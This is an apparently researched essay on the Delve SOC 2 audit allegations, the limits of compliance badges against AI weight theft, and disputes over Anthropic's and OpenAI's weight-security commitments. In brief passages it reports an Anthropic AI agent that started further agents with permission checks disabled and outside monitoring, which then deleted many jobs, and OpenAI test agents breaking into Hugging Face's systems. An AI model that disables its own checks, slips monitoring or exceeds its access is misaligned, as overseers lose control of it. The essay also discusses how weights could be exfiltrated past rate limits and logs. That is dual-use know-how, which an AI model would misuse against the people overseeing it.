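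Two other results in the same drafts are more telling. According to all 259 drafts, no customer had ended its contract with the company during the period, which is hard to believe of so many young businesses. All 259 also listed insurance against cyberattacks as a control, but the result beside it was about incidents, not whether the company had insurance. An auditor who had looked at even a few of the insurance policies would presumably have corrected that result.

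The drafts are therefore strong evidence that someone copied the results from a template without looking at each company. They do not show that any customer hid an incident or had poor security, or what the auditors did afterwards. DeepDelver compared drafts with the published reports of two customers, Ziina and Cluely, and found no differences in the text apart from the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If that is right, any testing the auditors did failed to change the text, even where it was plainly wrong.

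### Delve's defence

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that reports overlap because many companies adopt the same standard controls. Delve describes the board minutes and policies as starting points that customers must review and correct, and says its report templates come from auditors.

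Delve itself says that customers receive a draft to edit before the auditors test anything, which fits the leaked files. The favourable results in those files may have been placeholders that an auditor would replace after finding a problem. That would be risky but honest if the auditors did the testing. In its response, Delve defends standard wording in general but does not explain why the drafts already contained results.

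Kaushik first blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public, in an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces. By April the founders had a different explanation. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik writes that an attacker had apparently bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its data for a smear campaign. Both explanations could be true if an attacker found a file that Delve had left open. The attacker's motives do not change the contents of the drafts. Kaushik also confirmed that the file was genuine by calling it "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

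In the same statement, Delve apologised for falling short of its standards and announced that it was removing some audit firms from its network and stopping any automation that touches audits. It had earlier described the firms in its network as established and widely used. The changes suggest that Delve found something wrong, although it might have made them anyway to calm its customers.

Delve has also offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests. A new audit can show whether a customer's controls work now, but not whether the original audit took place. The original auditors' working papers could show that, because accountants have to record which evidence they examined and what they found. If the papers for several hundred customers listed records, dates and problems that differed from customer to customer, they would rebut most of DeepDelver's case.

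### Consequences for Delve and for SOC 2

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar called the departure "parting ways", The Tech reports. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* says technology companies also began to distance themselves from Delve. These were business decisions by people with reputations to protect, and they add little to the evidence about the audits.

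Chio noted in May 2026 that the allegations remained unproven. No public record of a charge, regulatory finding or court ruling against Delve had been found by early December.

Commentators on accounting and security have mostly treated the case as a symptom of a wider problem. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver says he has not verified the allegations but would call the case brazen "assurance fraud" if they hold up. He also blames the profession for letting SOC 2 become a box-ticking exercise. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to confirm that their auditor designed its own tests and received no ready-made conclusions.

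In *Delve into compliance theatre*, McKenzie argues that demand grew as such requirements spread from company to company, until they reached many firms that wanted to comply cheaply. DeepDelver's account of the price fits this. Delve first asked for $15,000 and then came down to $6,000, with ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. A buyer could have seen from this that some of the work would not be done, and DeepDelver concedes that there were many red flags.

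### Breaches at Delve's customers

Some of Delve's reported customers supply AI developers or the programs built on their models. One of them, LiteLLM, makes software that lets a program send requests to many AI models. Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, an entry on a jobs site, reports that LiteLLM dropped Delve for a rival, Vanta, after a malware incident. The entry is weak evidence even for that sequence of events, and it does not connect the malware to Delve's work.

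Mercor, which supplies data to several leading AI developers, also suffered a breach. On 1 April 2026, Lisa Gill filed a class action in California, alleging that the company had failed to maintain basic protections. The full title of *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance, blames Mercor's trust in a "fraudulent" start-up. This assumes that Delve committed fraud and that the fraud led to the breach.

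To connect a breach to a bad report, someone would have to find a control that the report wrongly described as working and that would have stopped the attack. A customer of the breached company might also have a claim if the customer would have chosen a different company after reading an honest report. Nobody appears to have shown either of these things for LiteLLM or Mercor.

We should also expect some breaches among Delve's customers. Delve said in its response that it had more than 1,700 customers, so with the same invented 5% chance of an incident in three months, about 85 would have one every quarter even if all their audits had been flawless. A higher rate than at similar companies with other auditors would be better evidence that the audits were flawed, although companies that choose the fastest audit may be more careless to begin with.

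A doubtful report doesn't prove weak security either. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may be true, but Scape's customers have only the company's word for it until another auditor checks the controls.

### What a badge says about stolen weights

Many AI developers list their certificates and security measures on a trust page on their website. SOC 2 often appears there beside ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. To get an ISO 27001 certificate, a company assesses its own risks, decides which ones to accept and chooses controls for the rest. A certification body checks that this process meets the standard and that the company follows it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

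A company writes its own trust page, so an auditor may not have checked the measures listed beside a badge. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's software produced a complete page before a customer had done any work, and that the page for DeepDelver's employer listed data-recovery exercises that never happened.

Even when the audit behind a badge was thorough, it settles little about whether a capable attacker could steal a model:

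| Question | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover every copy of the weights? | Only copies in the system that the company described | Only copies within the scope stated on the certificate |
| Which attackers must the controls stop? | The criteria set no minimum | The company decides in its risk assessment |
| How many people can copy the weights? | The full report may include this | The certificate does not include this |
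| Did anyone try to steal them? | Only if the company arranged a test with that aim | Only if the company arranged a test with that aim |
| When did the controls work? | During the period examined, as far as the samples show | The auditors check at intervals |

A genuine report still makes some failures less likely. Auditors commonly check whether a company removes the accounts of people who leave, fixes known flaws and requires more than a password to log in. These are the ordinary good practices that make up most of RAND's SL2. A developer could still get a favourable opinion without any of the measures that RAND adds at higher levels, such as limits on outgoing data, if it never listed them as controls.

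If a developer chose to include its research computers in the system covered by its SOC 2 report and listed a limit on outgoing data as a control, the auditor would have to test that limit and report the result. The full report would then be useful evidence about weight theft, but the badge on the developer's trust page would look the same with or without that test.

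## Anthropic's weight-security standard and the dispute over insiders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. It has also published a list of the attackers its weight security is meant to stop, which neither requires. The list was part of the ASL-3 Security Standard in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The list was specific enough for critics to compare with what they knew about the company, and they soon disagreed with Anthropic about whom it covered.

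### Attackers inside and outside the standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It sorts attackers like this:

| Attacker | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights | Yes |
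| Sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State-backed hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State-backed hackers who specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks from undiscovered flaws | No |

Anthropic left targeted state attacks and the strongest non-state groups out of the standard because it expected testing to confirm that its model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. The standard was mainly for models that could help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction, and a state weapons programme already has experts.

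The policy's executive summary is less precise. It promises high protection against "non-state attackers", a term that includes both an engineer who steals the weights for money and the ten or so groups in the last row. Readers who stopped at the summary would have thought the standard covered both.

### The main controls

Anthropic activated the standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed this protection, but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes the most important ones. Employees who need access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Staff computers block unapproved software. Some changes to sensitive code need additional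 reviews.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In an invented example, a model's weights take up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them out in about 27 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them over time. Such a cap does little against someone who copies the weights onto a disk at the machine itself and carries it out.

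Cloud companies that run Claude must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, access approval and protection against their own insiders. Anthropic admitted that its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it activated the standard, Anthropic rewrote the policy's footnote on insiders. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited and trained. Anthropic had therefore promised to stop an engineer who wanted to sell the weights for personal profit, even one who used them every day. The new footnote excludes that engineer, as well as any insider working for a state, however unskilled.

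Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its log of changes to the policy. The policy itself gives the reasons. Anthropic thought that if large numbers of amateurs ever got hold of an unrestricted model, it would more likely be through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number" of employees who could steal the weights therefore did not change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. With those, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

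Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected the day after the activation that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights, or how many employees can get access to one. If the term covers every way of working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, he thought a high fraction of the technical staff could have access.

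Greenblatt also doubted that a company could keep out criminal hackers without trying to stop its own engineers, because hackers often break into an employee's account and use its permissions. The standard still formally covers these hackers, since its footnote excludes dishonest engineers but not thieves who steal an honest engineer's password. However, many of the same controls have to stop both. A dishonest engineer has some advantages over a hacker, such as knowing the system and being able to talk a colleague into approving a request. But if Anthropic's controls could not be relied on against the engineer, they were probably not much better against a patient hacker with the engineer's account.

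The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic's defences had not met the old wording, in which case the company might briefly have been breaking its own policy. He acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. Nobody has publicly shown which explanation is right. He had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, but not about AI research, because a stolen model that speeds up research could help a less careful developer. He also gave Anthropic credit for explaining its changes in public, and said that other companies' security commitments were worse.

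Whether the change was minor depends on how many people it took out of scope, and "relatively small" could mean 20 engineers or 500.

### Habryka's argument about the cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied to him. Habryka's argument has five steps:

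1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and it makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. All three companies offer Claude to their cloud customers, Amazon and Google in a wide variety of regions. The weights are therefore probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to a machine that runs Claude, for instance by having someone alter the access logs.
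4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model.
5. Anthropic therefore lacks a protection that it promised.

Habryka inferred the fourth step partly from Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing, which recommends protections that he believed most data centres lacked. The cheap attacks on server memory that researchers published that autumn also make that step more plausible. A commenter on LessWrong objected that AWS designs its servers so that no operator can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that data-centre hardware could not yet resist people with unlimited physical access. Neither had a test of a machine that ran Claude.

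Habryka did not expect such a theft, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others told him that a theft would be a serious crime and would do Microsoft far more harm than good. He replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain, and that the policy lists types of attacker regardless of their motivation. He said he did not much care about Anthropic's security commitments as such, but wanted the policy to mean something.

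### What Anthropic's staff replied

Clinton wrote that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, and said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

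These two answers are consistent, but the second makes the first much less reassuring. Anthropic can truthfully say that ASL-3 protections apply in every data centre, even if the standard doesn't cover the attacker Habryka asked about.

Karnofsky also said that the scenario was out of scope. He argued that people at a cloud provider can be insiders too, citing a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. His main worry about these models was individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough.

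The policy's wording favours Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners' data centres separately. Karnofsky had a reasonable point that people with authorised access are hard to stop wherever they work. But someone who read that the standard covered corporate espionage teams would be unlikely to guess that it might exclude a Google executive as an "insider". Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people and was fairly confident that Karnofsky's reading was the unusual one. Karnofsky was not convinced, but he was not confident either.

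### How many people count as insiders

Habryka and Karnofsky also understood "access" differently. Habryka read the footnote literally, as covering anyone who could physically reach the machines or log in to them. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if cloud providers' staff counted as insiders, while he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100.

Karnofsky had taken the footnote to mean authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and he expected fewer of the excluded people to be outside the company than inside it. He conceded that, even after asking around, he did not know why the footnote was worded more broadly.

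Karnofsky's reading narrows the exclusion, but it also weakens his reply to Habryka. Under this reading, a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not an excluded insider, so Anthropic's promise applies if that manager helps an espionage team. Both men were unsure, but Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, while Habryka guessed that many of them could do it without too much trouble. By the end of the exchange, Habryka thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the motive and the opportunity.

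Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point. Habryka said it could be fine not to defend against large American competitors, as long as the policy said so. He called the wording a clear and preventable error but said it should not by itself change anyone's opinion of Anthropic very much.

| Point in dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether a cloud provider's staff can be "insiders" | A sentence in the policy |
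| Whether "access" means reaching the machines or having permission to use the weights | A sentence in the policy |
| How many people the exclusion covers | A count by Anthropic and its cloud providers |
| Whether a provider's own team could copy the weights | A test on the machines that run Claude |
| Whether a provider would ever try | Nothing available in advance, since it depends on executives' motives |

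Anthropic could have settled the two questions of wording at any time. Under its policy, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify the point in the next update. This makes the policy a weaker promise to outsiders, because Anthropic also decides what it means. The factual questions depend on information that only Anthropic and its providers have, so Habryka's accusation of a violation remains unproven.

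### Version 3 and SL4

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 2.2 had required protection against state-level thieves for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations call for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, so the policy does not promise SL4 at Anthropic. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threshold,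 and ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its AI development and published reports for the automated research threshold.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a better reason not to promise a pause than not to promise better security, since a company can often improve its security while it keeps working, though very strict security does slow research down. Anthropic also makes some conditional promises. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

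Two of the recommendations are relevant to the dispute about insiders. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even for malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, that access would not make it much easier to cause a catastrophe. The ASL-3 standard excludes many of these people from its scope. Anthropic also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, an explicit rule would put Habryka's scenario out of scope. But none of the changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.4 clarifies whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders today.

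Version 3 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. In it, Anthropic (2026) writes that it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, since no company knows what attackers will be able to do next year. Anthropic still promises that its protections will be at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but outsiders can hold it to that only if they know how rigorous the protections were then.

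### The weight-security appendices

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February with an appendix on weight security. It defines sophisticated insiders as before and still excludes them, along with states that use new kinds of attack.

Anthropic has given two different reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. In May 2025 it wrote that its models did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against such attackers would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Both can be true, but readers would learn only from the second that a dishonest engineer might succeed in stealing the weights.

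The appendix lists ten controls and describes several in more detail than the 2025 report did. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain the weights, and holders of powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. If someone uses stolen credentials from an unapproved network location, the system rejects the request. Anthropic withheld some details about one control, the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights.

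Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the report's appendix on weight security, which has the same main exclusions and ten controls. By this account, Anthropic says no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop the excluded attackers. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

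Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic has made more exceptions to its controls since February or has described existing ones more fully and then withheld the descriptions. They have to assume that any given control on the list, such as two-person approval, more likely than not has a caveat they can't see. Anthropic could probably have marked which controls had caveats without helping thieves much, although even that would suggest where to start looking.

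According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. Its models run on a growing number of machines at providers whose security is uneven. Capable models help attackers faster than defenders can improve. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways to get an unrestricted model. The remark about uneven security gives some support to Habryka's earlier suspicion that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's.

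An incident in the August report raises a further question about who counts as an insider. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover them. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring records to confirm this. The account mentions no theft of weights. The 2025 footnote does not specify whether an AI agent with an engineer's permissions counts as an insider. In the roadmap, Anthropic now refers to insiders "both human and AI".

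### The October 2026 roadmap update

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goals of two of its more ambitious security projects. In one, it prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, including on networks with no outside connection. It mainly wanted to learn how much this would reduce productivity, and did not focus on equally strict physical security. In May, Anthropic had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

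Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. If Claude ran only in Anthropic's data centres, no cloud provider's executive could send a team to the machines. Anthropic would then have to guard the buildings and vet the technicians itself.

For the other project, Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that the model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This is easy to mistake for protection against theft. Anthropic used to call it "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification".

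If an intruder replaces the weights on a server with an altered copy that gives users bad advice, the outputs no longer match what the approved weights would produce, so the check fails and the company finds out. If the intruder instead copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, the server keeps running the approved weights and every check passes. The thief can then run the stolen copy on other computers, where nobody checks its outputs.

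The method could help against one kind of theft, in which an intruder smuggles the weights out in small pieces disguised as the model's answers. A check could flag answers that the model would not have given, but it would not catch someone who took the weights out by another route. Anthropic's claim is accurate, because it describes the aim as confidence in the integrity of the model's output. But the company presents the project as security research, and elsewhere in the roadmap it defines security as preventing both theft and tampering, so readers could easily expect more from the method.

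### Criticism drawn from Anthropic's own documents

Most of these criticisms rely on documents that Anthropic chose to publish. Habryka could accuse the company of breaking a promise about corporate espionage teams only because it had named them. A promise of "industry-leading security" would have been too vague to check against the facts.

Press coverage of the August Risk Report followed the same pattern. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised one of its risk estimates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) took its headline from a failure that Anthropic itself had disclosed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more generous in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). He would have expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal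 them all, so the company's report moderately improved his opinion of it.

Some readers won't make that allowance, which gives developers a reason to publish less. In his exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky said the policy's level of detail was probably not a good idea. Version 3 no longer contains the list of attackers that Habryka quoted, though the Risk Reports include a shorter one.

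## Other developers' security wording and statements after breaches

Habryka could argue with Anthropic about insiders because the company had specified in writing which insiders it meant. Most of its competitors have put less in writing. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of them cover the security of model weights, and the exception is Naver, a South Korean company. Some other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

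### Promises of an outcome and lists of controls

Some developers promise an outcome by naming the attackers who should fail to steal the model weights, while others list the controls they use. Readers want to know the outcome, but they have to take the promise on trust unless the developer provides evidence. A list of controls is easier to audit, but readers have to work out which attackers it would stop.

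OpenAI's current wording is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document it published with that model. Google's is in its 2026 Frontier Safety Framework. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table describes the 2025 policies on METR's list, which the companies may have revised since.

| Developer | Attacker named | Level or standard | Boundary | Evidence offered |
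|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Insiders, and threats in general | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, but no Security Level | Systems used to develop and run its models, with no separate promise for cloud partners | Internal and outside assessments, without their results |
| Google DeepMind | Implied by the recommended level | RAND's levels, plus Google's own "2+" | Not specified | Google's judgement of what is adequate |
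| Meta | None | None | Not specified | None |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | None | Not specified | Attack exercises, with outsiders where appropriate |
| Amazon | None | None | Amazon's own cloud | A description of existing controls |
| xAI | A motivated non-state actor | None | Not specified | None |

xAI made the boldest promise, that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, this includes a large criminal group, and also an xAI engineer who wants to sell the weights. Microsoft promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats for high-risk models. That sounds stronger than Anthropic's standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders. But Microsoft did not define "insider threats", and "most" may apply to them too, so the two companies could have much the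 same security.

Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Since Meta decides what is practicable, even a successful theft would not show that it had broken the promise.

Amazon and OpenAI mainly list controls, as does Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper recommends giving people access only while they need it, requiring security keys, and having a dedicated team monitor how each person uses their access. It also acknowledges that building a model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights.

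### OpenAI's security principles

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the security practices OpenAI requires for models with "High" capability, such as those that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The practices include layered defences, access limited to those who need it, checks on suppliers, round-the-clock monitoring, simulated attacks and independent audits. OpenAI also promised to publish summaries of audit findings from time to time.

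The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". RAND's scale supports this objection. RAND sets a minimum number of independent security layers for each of its higher levels, while OpenAI asks for "multiple defensive barriers". OpenAI limits access by job function and says access "may require additional approvals", but it sets no maximum number of people. A company at RAND's SL2 and a company at SL4 could both adopt OpenAI's whole list of principles unchanged.

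The post's author wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, publish its record of security incidents, and make it very hard even for staff to download the weights. The author also wanted results, such as a statement that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. The author is hostile to OpenAI in general and accuses it of abandoning promises whenever convenient, but the objection to the principles does not depend on distrusting the company.

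OpenAI's framework lets it redact or summarise what it publishes about safeguards to protect safety or intellectual property. There is a good case for withholding some details. If a thief knows that an alarm sounds when more than 10 gigabytes leave a protected network in a day, they can take nine a day and have a two-terabyte model in a little over seven months. A list of unfixed weaknesses would help the thief even more. But the thief would gain little from learning, for example, that OpenAI had planned its defences against criminal groups, or that a hired team had spent six weeks trying to reach the model's weights and failed.

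OpenAI already publishes results of this kind about jailbreaks. The *GPT-5* system card reports that 19 testers with doctoral-level training in biology worked for about 380 hours and submitted 46 potential jailbreaks, three of which gave information useful for making a weapon. OpenAI did not publish the jailbreaks themselves. The card's paragraph on weight theft contains no test, number or result. A company can sometimes patch a jailbreak in days, while a weakness in a network may take months to fix. That is a reason to publish the results of a security test late, or to leave out the method, but not to withhold the fact that the test took place.

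### What later system cards added

The GPT-5 card's paragraph on weight theft repeats one from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card, published a few weeks earlier, with little changed except the product's name. Both versions mention access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, along with teams that detect intrusions, study threats and watch for dishonest insiders.

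The Astra card of September 2026 lists the same four measures and the same three teams. It adds stronger isolation of the networks used for higher-risk research, and automated tests of the barriers around programs and networks. It also describes the teams' work more modestly. In the 2025 wording, they helped ensure that threats were "identified and blocked quickly", while in the Astra card they "help identify, investigate, and respond to threats".

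Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. This is a real addition, because a thief could steal a checkpoint instead of the finished model. But OpenAI had already stated in its governance framework that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and it does not explain what is different for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in August, also without saying who can trigger decryption.

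Many of the 2026 measures seem intended to keep OpenAI's models from getting out. OpenAI concentrated on this after AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that summer. An isolated network also hinders thieves, so the work probably made the weights safer, but OpenAI has published no estimate of how much.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework had a stricter rule for models with "Critical" capability, which required OpenAI to halt their development until it had specified security controls that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of these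 requirements, such as stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. OpenAI had evidently set some standard, but neither that post nor the security section of the Astra card specifies which thieves a Critical model's protection should stop, so outsiders cannot judge whether the standard was high enough.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is a promise of an outcome, and OpenAI names two ways the harm could happen: malicious people could use the model, or the model could act without authorisation. The main safeguards are the model's refusals, filters on what users ask and receive, and monitoring. None of these would restrain a thief who ran a stolen copy. The conclusion may well be right for the model OpenAI runs on its own servers, but readers could easily take it to cover theft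 as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is also organised around containing models, testing their alignment and preventing misuse.

### What "no model weights were accessed" would require

After a breach, an AI developer usually wants to reassure people that the intruder did not get the weights. To support the sentence "no model weights were accessed", it needs records of every route by which someone could have reached a copy:

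| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of stored files | Which account opened or copied the weights | Forgotten copies in backups or old experiments |
| Requests to the key service | Which account had the weights decrypted | Theft from a server that had already loaded them |
| Programs run on those servers | Which jobs could read the decrypted weights | Someone who controls the machine underneath, such as a cloud administrator |
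| Outgoing network traffic | How much data left, and where it went | Slow theft, or a disk that someone carried out |
| Visits to the data centre | Who reached the hardware | A dishonest technician with a genuine repair to do |

The records must also go back to before the break-in. If an intruder got in during March and the company keeps its logs for 90 days, investigators who start in September will have no logs from the spring. The intruder must also have been unable to edit the logs, so the company has to store them on a separate system with different administrators.

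OpenAI's governance framework includes "detailed logging" among the access controls for unreleased weights. For the software interfaces through which staff work with a model's parameters, OpenAI promises to limit the rate of access and makes access "subject to monitoring", but it says only that grants of access "may be monitored and logged". In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs in its research environment. It also disclosed that its monitoring of models had not covered every run in which a model used tools. These statements don't show that records of access to the weights were missing, but they do suggest that even a leading developer's records are still incomplete.

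"We found no sign that anyone accessed the weights" is a weaker statement than "nobody accessed the weights", and how much weaker depends on how likely the records were to reveal a theft. Suppose that investigators start out thinking there is a probability p that the intruder took the weights, and that the records would reveal such a theft with probability d. If they search and find nothing, and an innocent intrusion never looks like a theft, the remaining probability is:

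p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability of theft was 10% before investigators searched the records, and they found no sign of access. If the records would reveal 95% of thefts, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If they would reveal only half, it falls to about 5.3%. If the relevant logging was switched off, it stays at 10%, however long the investigators searched. In all three cases, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no sign of access.

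A company with patchy logs can sometimes still be fairly confident that an intruder did not reach the model weights. It can be if the systems the intruder entered have no connection to those that hold the weights, and no password stored in one works in the other. Outsiders would then want to know who had checked the separation, and when.

The same caution applies to the industry's record as a whole. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that as of December 2025 there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft. This careful wording leaves room for thefts that nobody noticed and thefts that a company noticed but kept quiet about.

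### The Cathedral intrusion and the OpenAI arrest

In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which sets terms for outsiders who look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

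The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cathedral reported reaching staff messages, while Anthropic's "conversations" presumably meant customers' chats with Claude. They don't seem to conflict about the weights, since a company would not keep weights on the systems Cathedral described. Anthropic's statement is also plausible given its published controls, which allow only approved devices to log in to the systems that contain the weights and require a second employee to approve access.

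But internal messages can help a thief who comes back later, because they may reveal who can approve access to the weights, which suppliers the company uses, or even a password. RAND's list of attack vectors includes many such indirect steps. Anthropic could be right that the weights were safe in October, and Cathedral could also be right that the intrusion was serious.

The intrusion also gave Anthropic an unusual chance to check its logs against the intruders' own account. Real thieves don't explain what they did, but Cathedral's researchers could presumably list every system their agents had entered and when. If Anthropic's logs included all of those steps, its statement about the weights would deserve more trust. Any gaps would show where a real thief could have gone unseen. Neither side is known to have published such a comparison.

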